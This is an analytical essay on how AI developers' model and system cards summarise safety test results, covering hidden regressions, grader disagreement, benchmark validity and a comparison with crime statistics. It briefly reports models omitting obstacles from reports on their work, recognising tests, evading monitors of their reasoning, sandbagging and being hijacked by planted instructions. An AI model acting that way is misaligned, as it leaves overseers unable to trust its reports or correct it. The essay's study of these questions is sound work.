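xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses a refusal test that covers serious crimes, such as creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company concluded that the model presented a low risk overall "for malicious use and loss of control". That may well be true, but it is a narrow claim. Bad medical advice isn't normally a crime that the user is trying to commit, so a model could give a great deal of it and still do perfectly on this test.

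Sometimes readers can't tell whether the developer ran a test. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. When a card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston complained to Fortune that it lacked key results, such as the results of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Bankston said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model reached all its users.

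Google also sometimes infers one model's results from another's. Its "frontier safety" tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Google didn't run the full set on Gemini 2.5 Flash because the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had stayed below the danger levels. The inference is sound because a weaker model is unlikely to be better at cyberattacks.

The same reasoning is weaker for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on results from the model's predecessor, 3.7 Flash, which is less capable at software engineering and office work. Google DeepMind says its assessments found no material increase in the dangerous abilities it tracks, but the card contains no numbers to support this. There was also little room for error, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had already reached Google's alert thresholds, which are set below the levels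 it considers critical, for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Google's tables and its summaries

Google's cards are the easiest to follow over time because each compares a new model with an older one using mostly the same rows. Automated graders score the models' responses to text prompts, multilingual prompts and prompts with images. Newer cards add a row for unjustified refusals, where the model declines a borderline request it could have answered safely.

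The table gives changes in percentage points, and lower is better in every column. The figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), and from four 2026 cards: *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and the 3.8 Flash card.

| New model | Older model | Text | Several languages | Images | Unjustified refusals | Google's verdict on safety |
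|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview (April 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | – | None |
| 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | – | None |
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 | Outperforms |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 | Outperforms |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 | Outperforms |
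| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 | Similar |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 | Similar, but slightly worse outside English |

The changes in a column can't be added together. Google says in each of these cards that it has improved its tests and that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety results worsened the most. The April preview broke the safety rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 points on text and 9.6 on images, and the version released in June was worse still. Google printed both sets of results side by side in the model card, but the card's section on known safety limitations doesn't mention the rise in violations. There, Google DeepMind says the main limitations "are related to tone", because the model could sound preachy, even though tone had improved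 by 12.7 points.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". That fits the text results, which improved by 10.4 points, but the summary leaves out a 3.1-point rise in the violation rate on images.

The August 2026 card is a milder case. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to its predecessor on safety and tone, although its violation rate on text was 1.17 points higher. "Similarly" is defensible because results in several languages were slightly better and image results hadn't changed.

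Google's wording depends on the direction of the change, which is harder to defend. In July, a fall of 1.35 points on text was part of the reason Google DeepMind said that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" the previous model. A month later, it described a new model as performing similarly after a rise of nearly the same size. The July card also counted a fall of 5.45 points across several languages as outperforming, while in September Google DeepMind said a model with a rise of 5.4 points had "regressed slightly". Still, the September summary does mention that regression, which is the largest rise of 2026 in the table.

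All five Google cards that report unjustified refusals show an increase, and all five summaries describe these refusals as low. Both could be true, but readers can't check whether refusals are low because Google publishes only the change, not the level.

The safety results are also hard to interpret because they don't include absolute rates. A rise of 1.17 percentage points could more than double a violation rate, from 1% to 2.17%, or barely change it, from 20% to 21.17%.

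The cards also don't give the number of prompts. If the older model's rate was 5% and each model answered a separate set of prompts, Google would have needed about 3,000 prompts per model for a rise of 1.17 points to reach two standard errors, but only about 200 for a rise of 5.4 points. The August result could therefore easily be noise. The September result is much less likely to be, unless the test was very small or many of its prompts were nearly identical.

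### One row for six kinds of harm

Google's rows separate prompts by format, with no separate row for any of the harms its policies cover. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists six kinds of content that the model shouldn't produce: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

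The 10.4-point improvement on text could therefore include a large fall in explicit stories and a small rise in dangerous medical advice. The card contains no evidence either way. Child safety is a partial exception, because Google says separately that its models met the thresholds its experts require before a launch, though it doesn't give those results either.

Even finding the list of harms means following references through several model cards. The 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for its safety policies, that card refers them to 3.6 Flash, and the references continue through 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in December 2025.

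MLCommons gives more detail about each harm. Its AILuminate benchmark grades the twelve hazards separately, so a buyer can see if a chatbot with a good overall grade did poorly on, say, privacy. MLCommons also runs the same test on every company's system, whereas each developer designs its own test.

However, the grades are coarse. "Good" covers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's violation rate, so a model's violations in a category could more than double, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the reference rate, without changing its grade. MLCommons therefore gives only a rough level for each harm, and Google's precise change covers all the harms together. A reader would need a precise change for each harm to find out whether one kind is getting worse.

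### How Google explains a worse result

Google gives a reason not to worry much about these losses. It expects its automated results to vary, so people review the responses the grader flagged. Google writes in every card in the table that this review confirmed losses "were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious".

Human review is a good idea, and it is more than many benchmarks offer. But Google groups false positives with responses that weren't egregious, and it doesn't publish how many there were of each. A false positive is a harmless response that the grader flagged by mistake, so it shouldn't count at all. A response that isn't egregious is still a mild violation. If nine tenths of the flagged responses were false positives, the model would be much safer than its score suggests, but if nine tenths were mild violations, the score would be about right and the remaining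 question would be how much mild violations matter.

False positives, like any grader error, can produce a rise only if the new model triggers more of them than the old one did. The reviewers could check this by looking at flagged responses from both models, but Google doesn't say whether they did.

Like the review of HaloGuard's errors, this review can only improve the model's results, because it covers only the responses that the grader flagged and misses any harmful ones that the grader passed.

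Google seems to apply this explanation more to worse results than to better ones. In the results for Gemini 3 Pro, it labelled all three increases "non-egregious", including the one in unjustified refusals, but put no label on the 10.4-point improvement on text. If most flagged responses are mistakes or mild cases, much of that improvement probably consists of fewer mistakes and fewer mild cases. The explanation would then be a reason to discount the improvement on text as well as the 3.1-point rise on images.

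The explanation has also become less informative. In June 2025, Google DeepMind said the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. Readers can judge from this whether the losses matter to them, since a company that runs a writing tool might not mind but a school probably would.

Google also explained that violations rose because it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to stop refusing requests that earlier models had wrongly turned down. The model's score for following instructions while staying safe rose by 33.5 points. The extra violations look like a side effect of a change that most users wanted. Knowing the cause helps to interpret the figure, but the violations still occur, just as households still had to make the mortgage payments that RPIX left out.

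The later cards repeat the sentence about false positives without the details. It even appears in the May 2026 card, where none of the three safety rows got worse, so "losses" may mean individual responses that failed. Either way, readers learn nothing specific from it about the model each card describes.

Google's better evidence comes from specialists outside the development team who manually try to make each model misbehave. For both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, they found content safety similar to or better than the previous model's. This supports Google's view that the August rise was unimportant, but it is less reassuring about the 5.4-point rise in September because Google doesn't say which languages the specialists used.

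### What OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic single out

A safety summary can include bad news, as the one in OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 does. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that summary, in which OpenAI says its two new models, Astra and Sol, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also says it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after it saw the models become easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety training.

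The overview also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A reader who stopped after the overview would know about all four problems. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often harsh about OpenAI, gave the company credit for reporting the jailbreak results plainly.

The overview also says that the models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The tests could plausibly become more misleading if models increasingly recognise them, since a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. That concern would also apply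 to Google's "performs similarly". Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test environment.

A short overview has to leave things out. The seven highlights that Mowshowitz lists don't mention mental health or users under 18, though OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on each. Their absence is no sign that either got worse, and Mowshowitz says he skips results that look as expected.

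xAI's results show how much can depend on which row a reader looks at. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model complied with none of the harmful requests in the chat test, to two decimal places. Its rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model working as an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and 0.33 on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can hijack it. Lower is better on all three.

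A summary based only on the chat test would make the model look nearly perfect, even though it fails about a third of the time on the agent tests. Averaging the scores would give about 0.21, which doesn't describe either situation. xAI listed each test separately in its table, so readers can see the weak results.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 has unusually specific headings for behaviour that is hard to measure, with separate sections on sycophancy, bias in favour of AI, subtle sabotage and "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming on a test. If a developer dropped one of these sections from a later card, readers could see the gap in the contents, but hardly anyone would notice a missing test if the tests were all combined into one alignment score.

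Developers that report on more harms have more chances to look bad, so it matters whether outsiders reward them for doing so. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because it runs a broader set of tests. Anthropic had the best overall grade, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, but the overall grade covers much more than testing.

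### When the test changes

Developers have good reasons to replace tests, even when doing so breaks a series of results. xAI's chat test is saturated, meaning that a model already scores 0.00 and a better one would get the same score. Prompts also go out of date, and Google says it revises its own to keep them balanced and to reduce its grader's mistakes.

Changing a safety test's prompts or grader creates a series break, like the one when Britain's inflation target moved to the CPI. Even if the model is exactly the same, the violation rate will jump if the developer replaces easy prompts with ones that earlier models failed, and fall if it replaces a grader that flags too much.

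Practically every Google model card starts a new series of safety results that can't be directly compared with earlier ones. Google says so in each of the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists all its cards by date, gives their release dates as 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. The July card reports a 5.45-point fall in the violation rate across several languages, and the September card reports a 5.4-point rise. The two figures could come from different prompts and graders, so they don't show whether the September model undid July's improvement.

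Readers can trust the direction of change within a single card more than the direction across several, because Google says it measures each new model against the older one named in that card's table. Small losses or gains could build up over a year of releases without any card showing a change of more than a point or two.

Google has also replaced a row of the table. The 2.5 Flash card has a score for following instructions while remaining safe, where higher is better. By the 3 Pro card, Google had replaced it with a score for unjustified refusals, where lower is better. The two tests cover similar ground, but the first score had improved by 33.5 points in the last card here that included it, while the second has risen, which means worsened, in every card. A footnote in the 3.8 Flash card still explains how to read the instruction-following score, though the score is no longer in the table.

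Descriptions have replaced numbers elsewhere in the cards. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 in stealth. In August 2026, it reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at stealth and better at situational awareness. Google did disclose the situational awareness result, which is a warning, but the card doesn't give the number of challenges the newer model solved.

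OpenAI has also changed its system cards, mostly by adding to them. The main section on harmful requests was called "Disallowed Content" in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May and "Safe Completions" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September. Both sections include "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", so the new title doesn't necessarily mean a new test. The September card added sections on users under 18 and on agents, and the October card for Sol and Luna added another mental health benchmark.

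By contrast, one test seems to have lost its separate section. The cards of 3 September and 7 October have a section on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on jailbreaks but no separate one for these longer attacks. OpenAI may have moved the results into the general section or decided that an addendum didn't need them, so the missing section alone doesn't show that Terra did badly.

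xAI has reorganised its cards as well. It divided xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both good and bad uses. By April 2026 the first two had become "malicious use" and "loss of control". Reorganising a card doesn't change the model, but an outsider comparing summaries from the two years would be comparing different groups of tests.

xAI also provides the best example of continuity. For Grok 4 Fast, it said that it was reusing the refusal test it had introduced with Grok 4, which makes the two results comparable. A developer can do this even after a test has saturated. It costs little to run an old test again, and if a model that used to score zero suddenly scores 5%, something has gone wrong.

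### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. Persuasion meant the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or get them to act on its arguments, for example in a large propaganda campaign. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

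OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations. Under the revised framework, a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion probably fits the last condition least well, since public opinion tends to shift gradually and can shift back.

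There is a case for leaving propaganda out of a framework designed to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the damage depends a lot on who is using the model and how many people they reach. An investigator who finds a network of fake accounts learns more about both than a tester who asks whether a chatbot can write a convincing essay.

The rating of OpenAI's o1 model doesn't show that the company dropped persuasion to avoid a bad result, although the timing invites some suspicion. In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating at which its own rules would have prevented a release. If later models had reached "high", OpenAI would have had to make them less persuasive or withhold them. But o1 also had a medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI kept tracking those.

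The change still means that readers who follow the tracked risks from card to card can't tell whether OpenAI's models have become more or less persuasive since o1. The tracked categories in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Other developers have continued to assess something similar. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 has a section on harmful manipulation. Google called its danger level for manipulation "exploratory" in November 2025 but had dropped that word by August 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about fifteen pages on manipulation.

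Google tests manipulation by having people talk to the model one on one and measuring whether their beliefs and behaviour change. In these tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash had some influence on people, but too little to reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind warns that such tests may underestimate what a model can do and that people with bad intentions could use it on a much larger scale. The results are therefore uncertain, but they at least provide a baseline for the next model.

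## Is the movement in hard-to-measure harms only noise?

Graders disagree, sometimes badly, about what counts as manipulation, a privacy violation or hateful speech, so the level of a violation rate for these harms is uncertain. But a change in the rate can still be real if the same grader judged both versions of the model. A developer could argue that changes in these results mean little and that a summary is clearer without them, but the evidence supports only part of that argument.

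### Five tests and five graders

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much a safety score depends on who writes the questions and who marks the answers. They used five public benchmarks, all of which draw their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI developers. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its grader, including the grader's scale and threshold, and then paired every set of prompts with every grader, for 25 combinations in all.

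They did this for 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, and six were versions that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further, often for a field such as finance. The other three were "abliterated", meaning someone had removed most of their tendency to refuse.

Each model answered each prompt once and all five graders judged the same answers, so chance variation in the answers can't explain why the graders differed. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the violation rate was 97% with the benchmark's own grader, which flags almost anything that looks like an answer. With the other four graders it was about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The lowest figure came from the JailbreakBench grader, which flags a response only if it contains specific harmful details.

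Changing the grader generally affected the results more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of the violation rate was 15.5 percentage points across graders and 9.9 across prompt sets. But the variation was larger across graders for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. The safer conclusion is that the grader and the prompts both matter a great deal.

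The choice of benchmark hardly affected which models ranked safest and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the safest three. The models in the middle moved around much more, and one finance model ranged over nine of the 13 places. This is a problem for buyers, who are more likely to be choosing between models of similar quality than between a good model and one with its refusals removed.

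### Do two privacy tests measure the same thing?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied a test that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure privacy, a model that does badly on one should do badly on the other. The two privacy results should also agree with each other more than either agrees with a result for a different harm, such as fraud, from its own benchmark, even though results from the same benchmark share a style and a grader.

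They ranked the 13 models in each category and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
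| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The top four categories pass the test, though by at most 0.03. The next three narrowly fail, and the last three fail badly. A model's privacy result on one of these benchmarks predicts its results for other harms on that benchmark better than it predicts its privacy result on another benchmark.

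The researchers also read the prompts that divided the graders most. Some of these prompts asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches could expose private information. Some graders penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only instructions someone could follow. On subjects such as race and politics, a grader with a broad standard might even flag a refusal because the model went on to explain itself.

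There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these correlations. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, so two benchmarks' "privacy" questions may cover different kinds of request. That mismatch, rather than any difficulty in judging privacy, could explain the low figure. The sample is also small. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks helps only a little, because every pair uses the same models. The abliterated models probably raise the correlations near the top of the table, since nearly any test will rate a model with its refusals removed as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this part of the study as exploratory.

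The study also compares different models at a single point in time, so it doesn't test whether two benchmarks would agree that a particular model had become worse at protecting privacy.

### How well graders agree on each harm

Other researchers have compared graders response by response, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

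Two graders who each pass 92% of responses would agree about 85% of the time even if they chose at random which ones to pass, so 85% agreement would give them a kappa of roughly zero. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one AI judge's safety verdicts in the operational misuse category matched those of other judges 84.6% of the time, but its kappa was 0.02, compared with 0.64 for violence and extremism.

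When kappa is near zero, graders may still agree that most responses are fine and disagree only about which few are not. The violation rate depends on those few. In a small pilot of 54 outputs, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) found that an AI judge gave the same label as Reynolds at least two thirds of the time on every type of judgment, but never on the outputs Reynolds had marked as a safety risk.

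Agreement between graders can vary less across categories than Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation, 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 even for deliberately ambiguous prompts. For the mental health conversations in *MHSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between experts and an AI judge was lower, at 0.33 to 0.39, though they gave the same verdict on 78% to 87% of responses.

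Graders may also differ in which harms they judge most strictly. The three automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had pairwise kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, and one of them, WildGuard, was more sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment. Switching to WildGuard could therefore make a model's record on hate speech look worse relative to its record on other harms.

Better instructions can probably remove some of the disagreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, people who graded responses with a specific rubric agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 and with the AI judge at 0.71. Their task was easier than judging harm in general, because each person only had to decide whether a response broke one particular rule. Still, the result suggests that a category can be hard to grade because its rules are vague, and a developer can fix vague rules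 without dropping the category.

### A wrong level can still show the right direction

If a grader catches a share q₁ of violations and correctly passes a share q₀ of harmless responses, the formula from Lee and colleagues for grader error implies that

measured change = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true change

A grader's fixed tendency to flag too much or too little doesn't change the direction of a trend. Suppose a grader catches only 60% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If the true violation rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the measured rate rises from 7.2% to 9.4%. Both measured rates are wrong and the rise is too small, but its direction is right.

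This works only if the grader is consistent, and the evidence on that is fairly reassuring. When Gringras had the same AI judge score 10,870 responses a second time, it gave the same label to 10,683 of them (98.3%).

A model's results can also vary when the same questions are repeated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested hosted models repeatedly on the same questions. A typical model's results changed on 2.8% of the questions with a stable grader, and on 25% with a grader that scored how closely an answer resembled a reference answer.

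Even if 25% of answers change, the overall score can move much less, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the score would typically move by less than 2 percentage points on a test of 817 questions, and by about 7 points in a category with only 50.

Training also adds variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the violation rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. That difference is noise to a researcher studying how the data affects a model, but people using the 82% version still get more violations. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, although the amount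 varied.

A fixed grader can still misjudge answers when a model's style changes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then tended to answer safety prompts with a single letter, and the grader, Llama Guard, marked many of those answers as unsafe. The measured violation rate rose from 27% to 49%, even though a single letter contains no harmful information. They recommend checking whether responses are coherent before interpreting the safety score.

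This example is extreme, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell expect a milder version as models write longer, more hedged replies than those used to validate the graders.

A grader can also be too consistent. Reynolds describes a study in which Alloula and colleagues gave AI judges altered definitions of safety. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, but following the new definitions would have changed more than 15%. A developer that measures the effect of a rule change by scoring the same responses under its old and new policies could therefore miss two thirds of that effect.

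One way to check a measured change is to compare it with the effect of a change that should do nothing. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) did this for models fine-tuned on harmless data in several languages. In one run, fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe responses in Korean by 14.1 points, according to an automated grader. Two random alterations to the model, equal in size to the fine-tuning change, each moved the rate by only 0.3 points, one up and one down. The rise therefore came from something specific to the fine-tuning and is hard to attribute to noise in the grader.

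### Can the other harms stand in for a missing one?

Leaving out a real change would matter little if the remaining categories changed in the same way. The best evidence that they might comes from Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results. Within a single benchmark, a model's ranking on other harms has a correlation of 0.69 with its ranking on privacy and 0.76 with its ranking on political campaigning. Models that refuse to help with fraud also tend to do well on the rest, so a core figure would put models in roughly the right order even without those categories.

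Some whole benchmarks also overlap heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests. A tester who already uses one would learn fairly little from the other about how models compare.

But the same study is the best evidence against relying on a core figure in general. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed them with item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question, from the equation

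probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question with a high value of *a* sharply separates safer models from less safe ones. The method gives each model one ability score per benchmark. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of underlying factors that could explain the scores of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

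They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65, so each partly predicts the other. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, which means that how firmly a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting whether it repeats common falsehoods.

Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A core figure that covers only harmful requests will therefore tend to improve as needless refusals get worse.

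The number of factors isn't settled. One criterion favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it robust only that there are at least two. They also warn that the factor names are just summaries. Somewhat oddly, Do-Not-Answer, another test of whether models refuse harmful requests, fell into the truthfulness group. The factors describe whole benchmarks, several of which mix many kinds of harm, so they don't show whether results on fraud could stand in for results on self-harm.

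Gringras's results suggest the same thing but are much less certain. He estimated the reliability of a four-benchmark composite at 0.25, based on five models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell overstate his findings when they cite them as evidence of "near-zero" agreement between benchmarks. Most of the random variance, 59%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

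When Gringras left out the sycophancy benchmark, the reliability estimate rose to 0.58, although its margin of error still included zero. Core figures are appealing for roughly this reason, since the average looks more dependable without the test whose results differ from the others. But removing that test does not change how much the models flatter their users.

These correlations all compare different models, but a developer leaving out a category needs to know whether harms change together when it updates one model. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on school maths problems, its violation rate fell substantially on SORRY-Bench but rose on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful prompts. The same grader judged both, so a change of grader can't explain the difference.

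### Averages that improved while one harm got worse

The clearest example in a published study comes from Google's Gemma models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that drew harmful responses from each generation, with the same AI judge throughout. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded. The last two rows are unweighted averages of Mitra's category results, so they differ slightly from the paper's overall rates.

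| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| All seven categories | 18.7 | 32.8 | 11.7 |
| Six categories, without misinformation | 19.1 | 25.0 | 4.8 |

From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the success rate for misinformation tripled while the average over all seven categories fell by more than a third. A report that left out misinformation as too hard to judge would have shown the average falling by three quarters.

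Misinformation is hard to judge. When Mitra used a larger model to check some of the responses the judge had labelled harmful, its labels matched the judge's on only 6 of the 9 misinformation responses. Mitra also ran the search only three times per model, and the results for Gemma 4 varied so much that its rise over Gemma 2 is only about two standard errors. But the jump from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is much too large to be explained by variation between runs. Even if a third of the harmful labels for misinformation were wrong in every generation, the rate would still have gone from about 11% for Gemma 2 to 53% for Gemma 3 and 35% for Gemma 4.

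A summary can also miss a decline in safety if it leaves out a type of input. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often on newer GPT models than on older ones, but attacks that included images succeeded 18% more often. The overall success rate rose by 8%, but a core figure based only on text would have shown an improvement.

Such regressions needn't be random. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless data weakened their safety unevenly. Safety was consistently more vulnerable for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so the researchers rejected random noise as the explanation. They suggested that the original safety training may have covered some harms better than others.

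*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a similar case. Fine-tuning damaged WildGuard, one of the automated graders mentioned above, in 14 of 22 categories, but its failure rate on physical harm stayed at 0%. After a repair, that rate rose to 10%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of physical-harm examples in the repair data.

New versions of a model don't always bring trade-offs like these. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether attackers can compromise coding agents, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 combinations of a task and the software running the agent. The newer model resisted the attack in 227 cases where the older one had failed, and the reverse happened in only seven. For two generations of Qwen, the counts were 310 and five. When results are this one-sided, leaving out a few tasks would hardly matter unless they were the ones that got worse.

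Other comparisons are more mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used the same 40 scenarios and the same four AI judges for old and new models from nine product families. Violations became less common in five families and more common in four.

The apparent trend also depends on which versions are compared. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of AI-written code, found that for three Chinese developers, the gap between writing code that works and writing code that is secure was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but had widened in between.

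## What did other fields find when they put excluded items back?

AI safety tests are too new for anyone to have restored excluded items to decades of results, but crime statisticians and accountants have done this in their own fields. In both, some of the excluded material turned out to matter, although putting it back caused new problems. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is different because the company's main safety figure had never covered that risk.

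### Five attacks at most

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a large sample of adults about crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months, including those they never reported to the police. If the same thing has happened to someone repeatedly, in similar circumstances and probably involving the same offenders, the interviewer records it as one series and notes the number of incidents. From the survey's start in the early 1980s until January 2019, statisticians counted no more than five incidents from any series. If a woman's partner hit her about every two weeks, she might report 24 assaults, but the official estimate would include only five.

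They did this to keep the estimates stable, as John Flatley, then head of crime statistics at the ONS, explained in a 2015 article reproduced by Lancaster University. Suppose three people in one year's sample say they suffered domestic abuse every day. Scaling their answers up to the whole population could add a million crimes to the estimate, and all of these would disappear if the next year's sample had nobody like them.

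Flatley's example is a little exaggerated, because the survey recorded at most 97 incidents in a series. Each respondent then represented about 1,300 adults on average, so three series of 97 would add around 370,000 crimes. But some respondents count for much more than the average. When the ONS tried removing the limit, one person added over 582,000 violent incidents to the national estimate, compared with about 30,000 under the limit. The estimate for all violence in the year to March 2018 was 1.3 million under the old method.

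The limit had almost no effect on the figures for crimes such as burglary, which rarely happen to the same household more than five times a year, but it had a large effect on the figures for violence. Walby, Towers and Francis (2014), in *The decline in the rate of domestic violence has stopped*, found that removing the limit raised measured violent crime by 60%. The increase was 70% for violence against women and 50% for violence against men. It was 100% for violence by acquaintances, 70% for domestic violence and 20% for violence by strangers.

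### Did the limit hide a rise?

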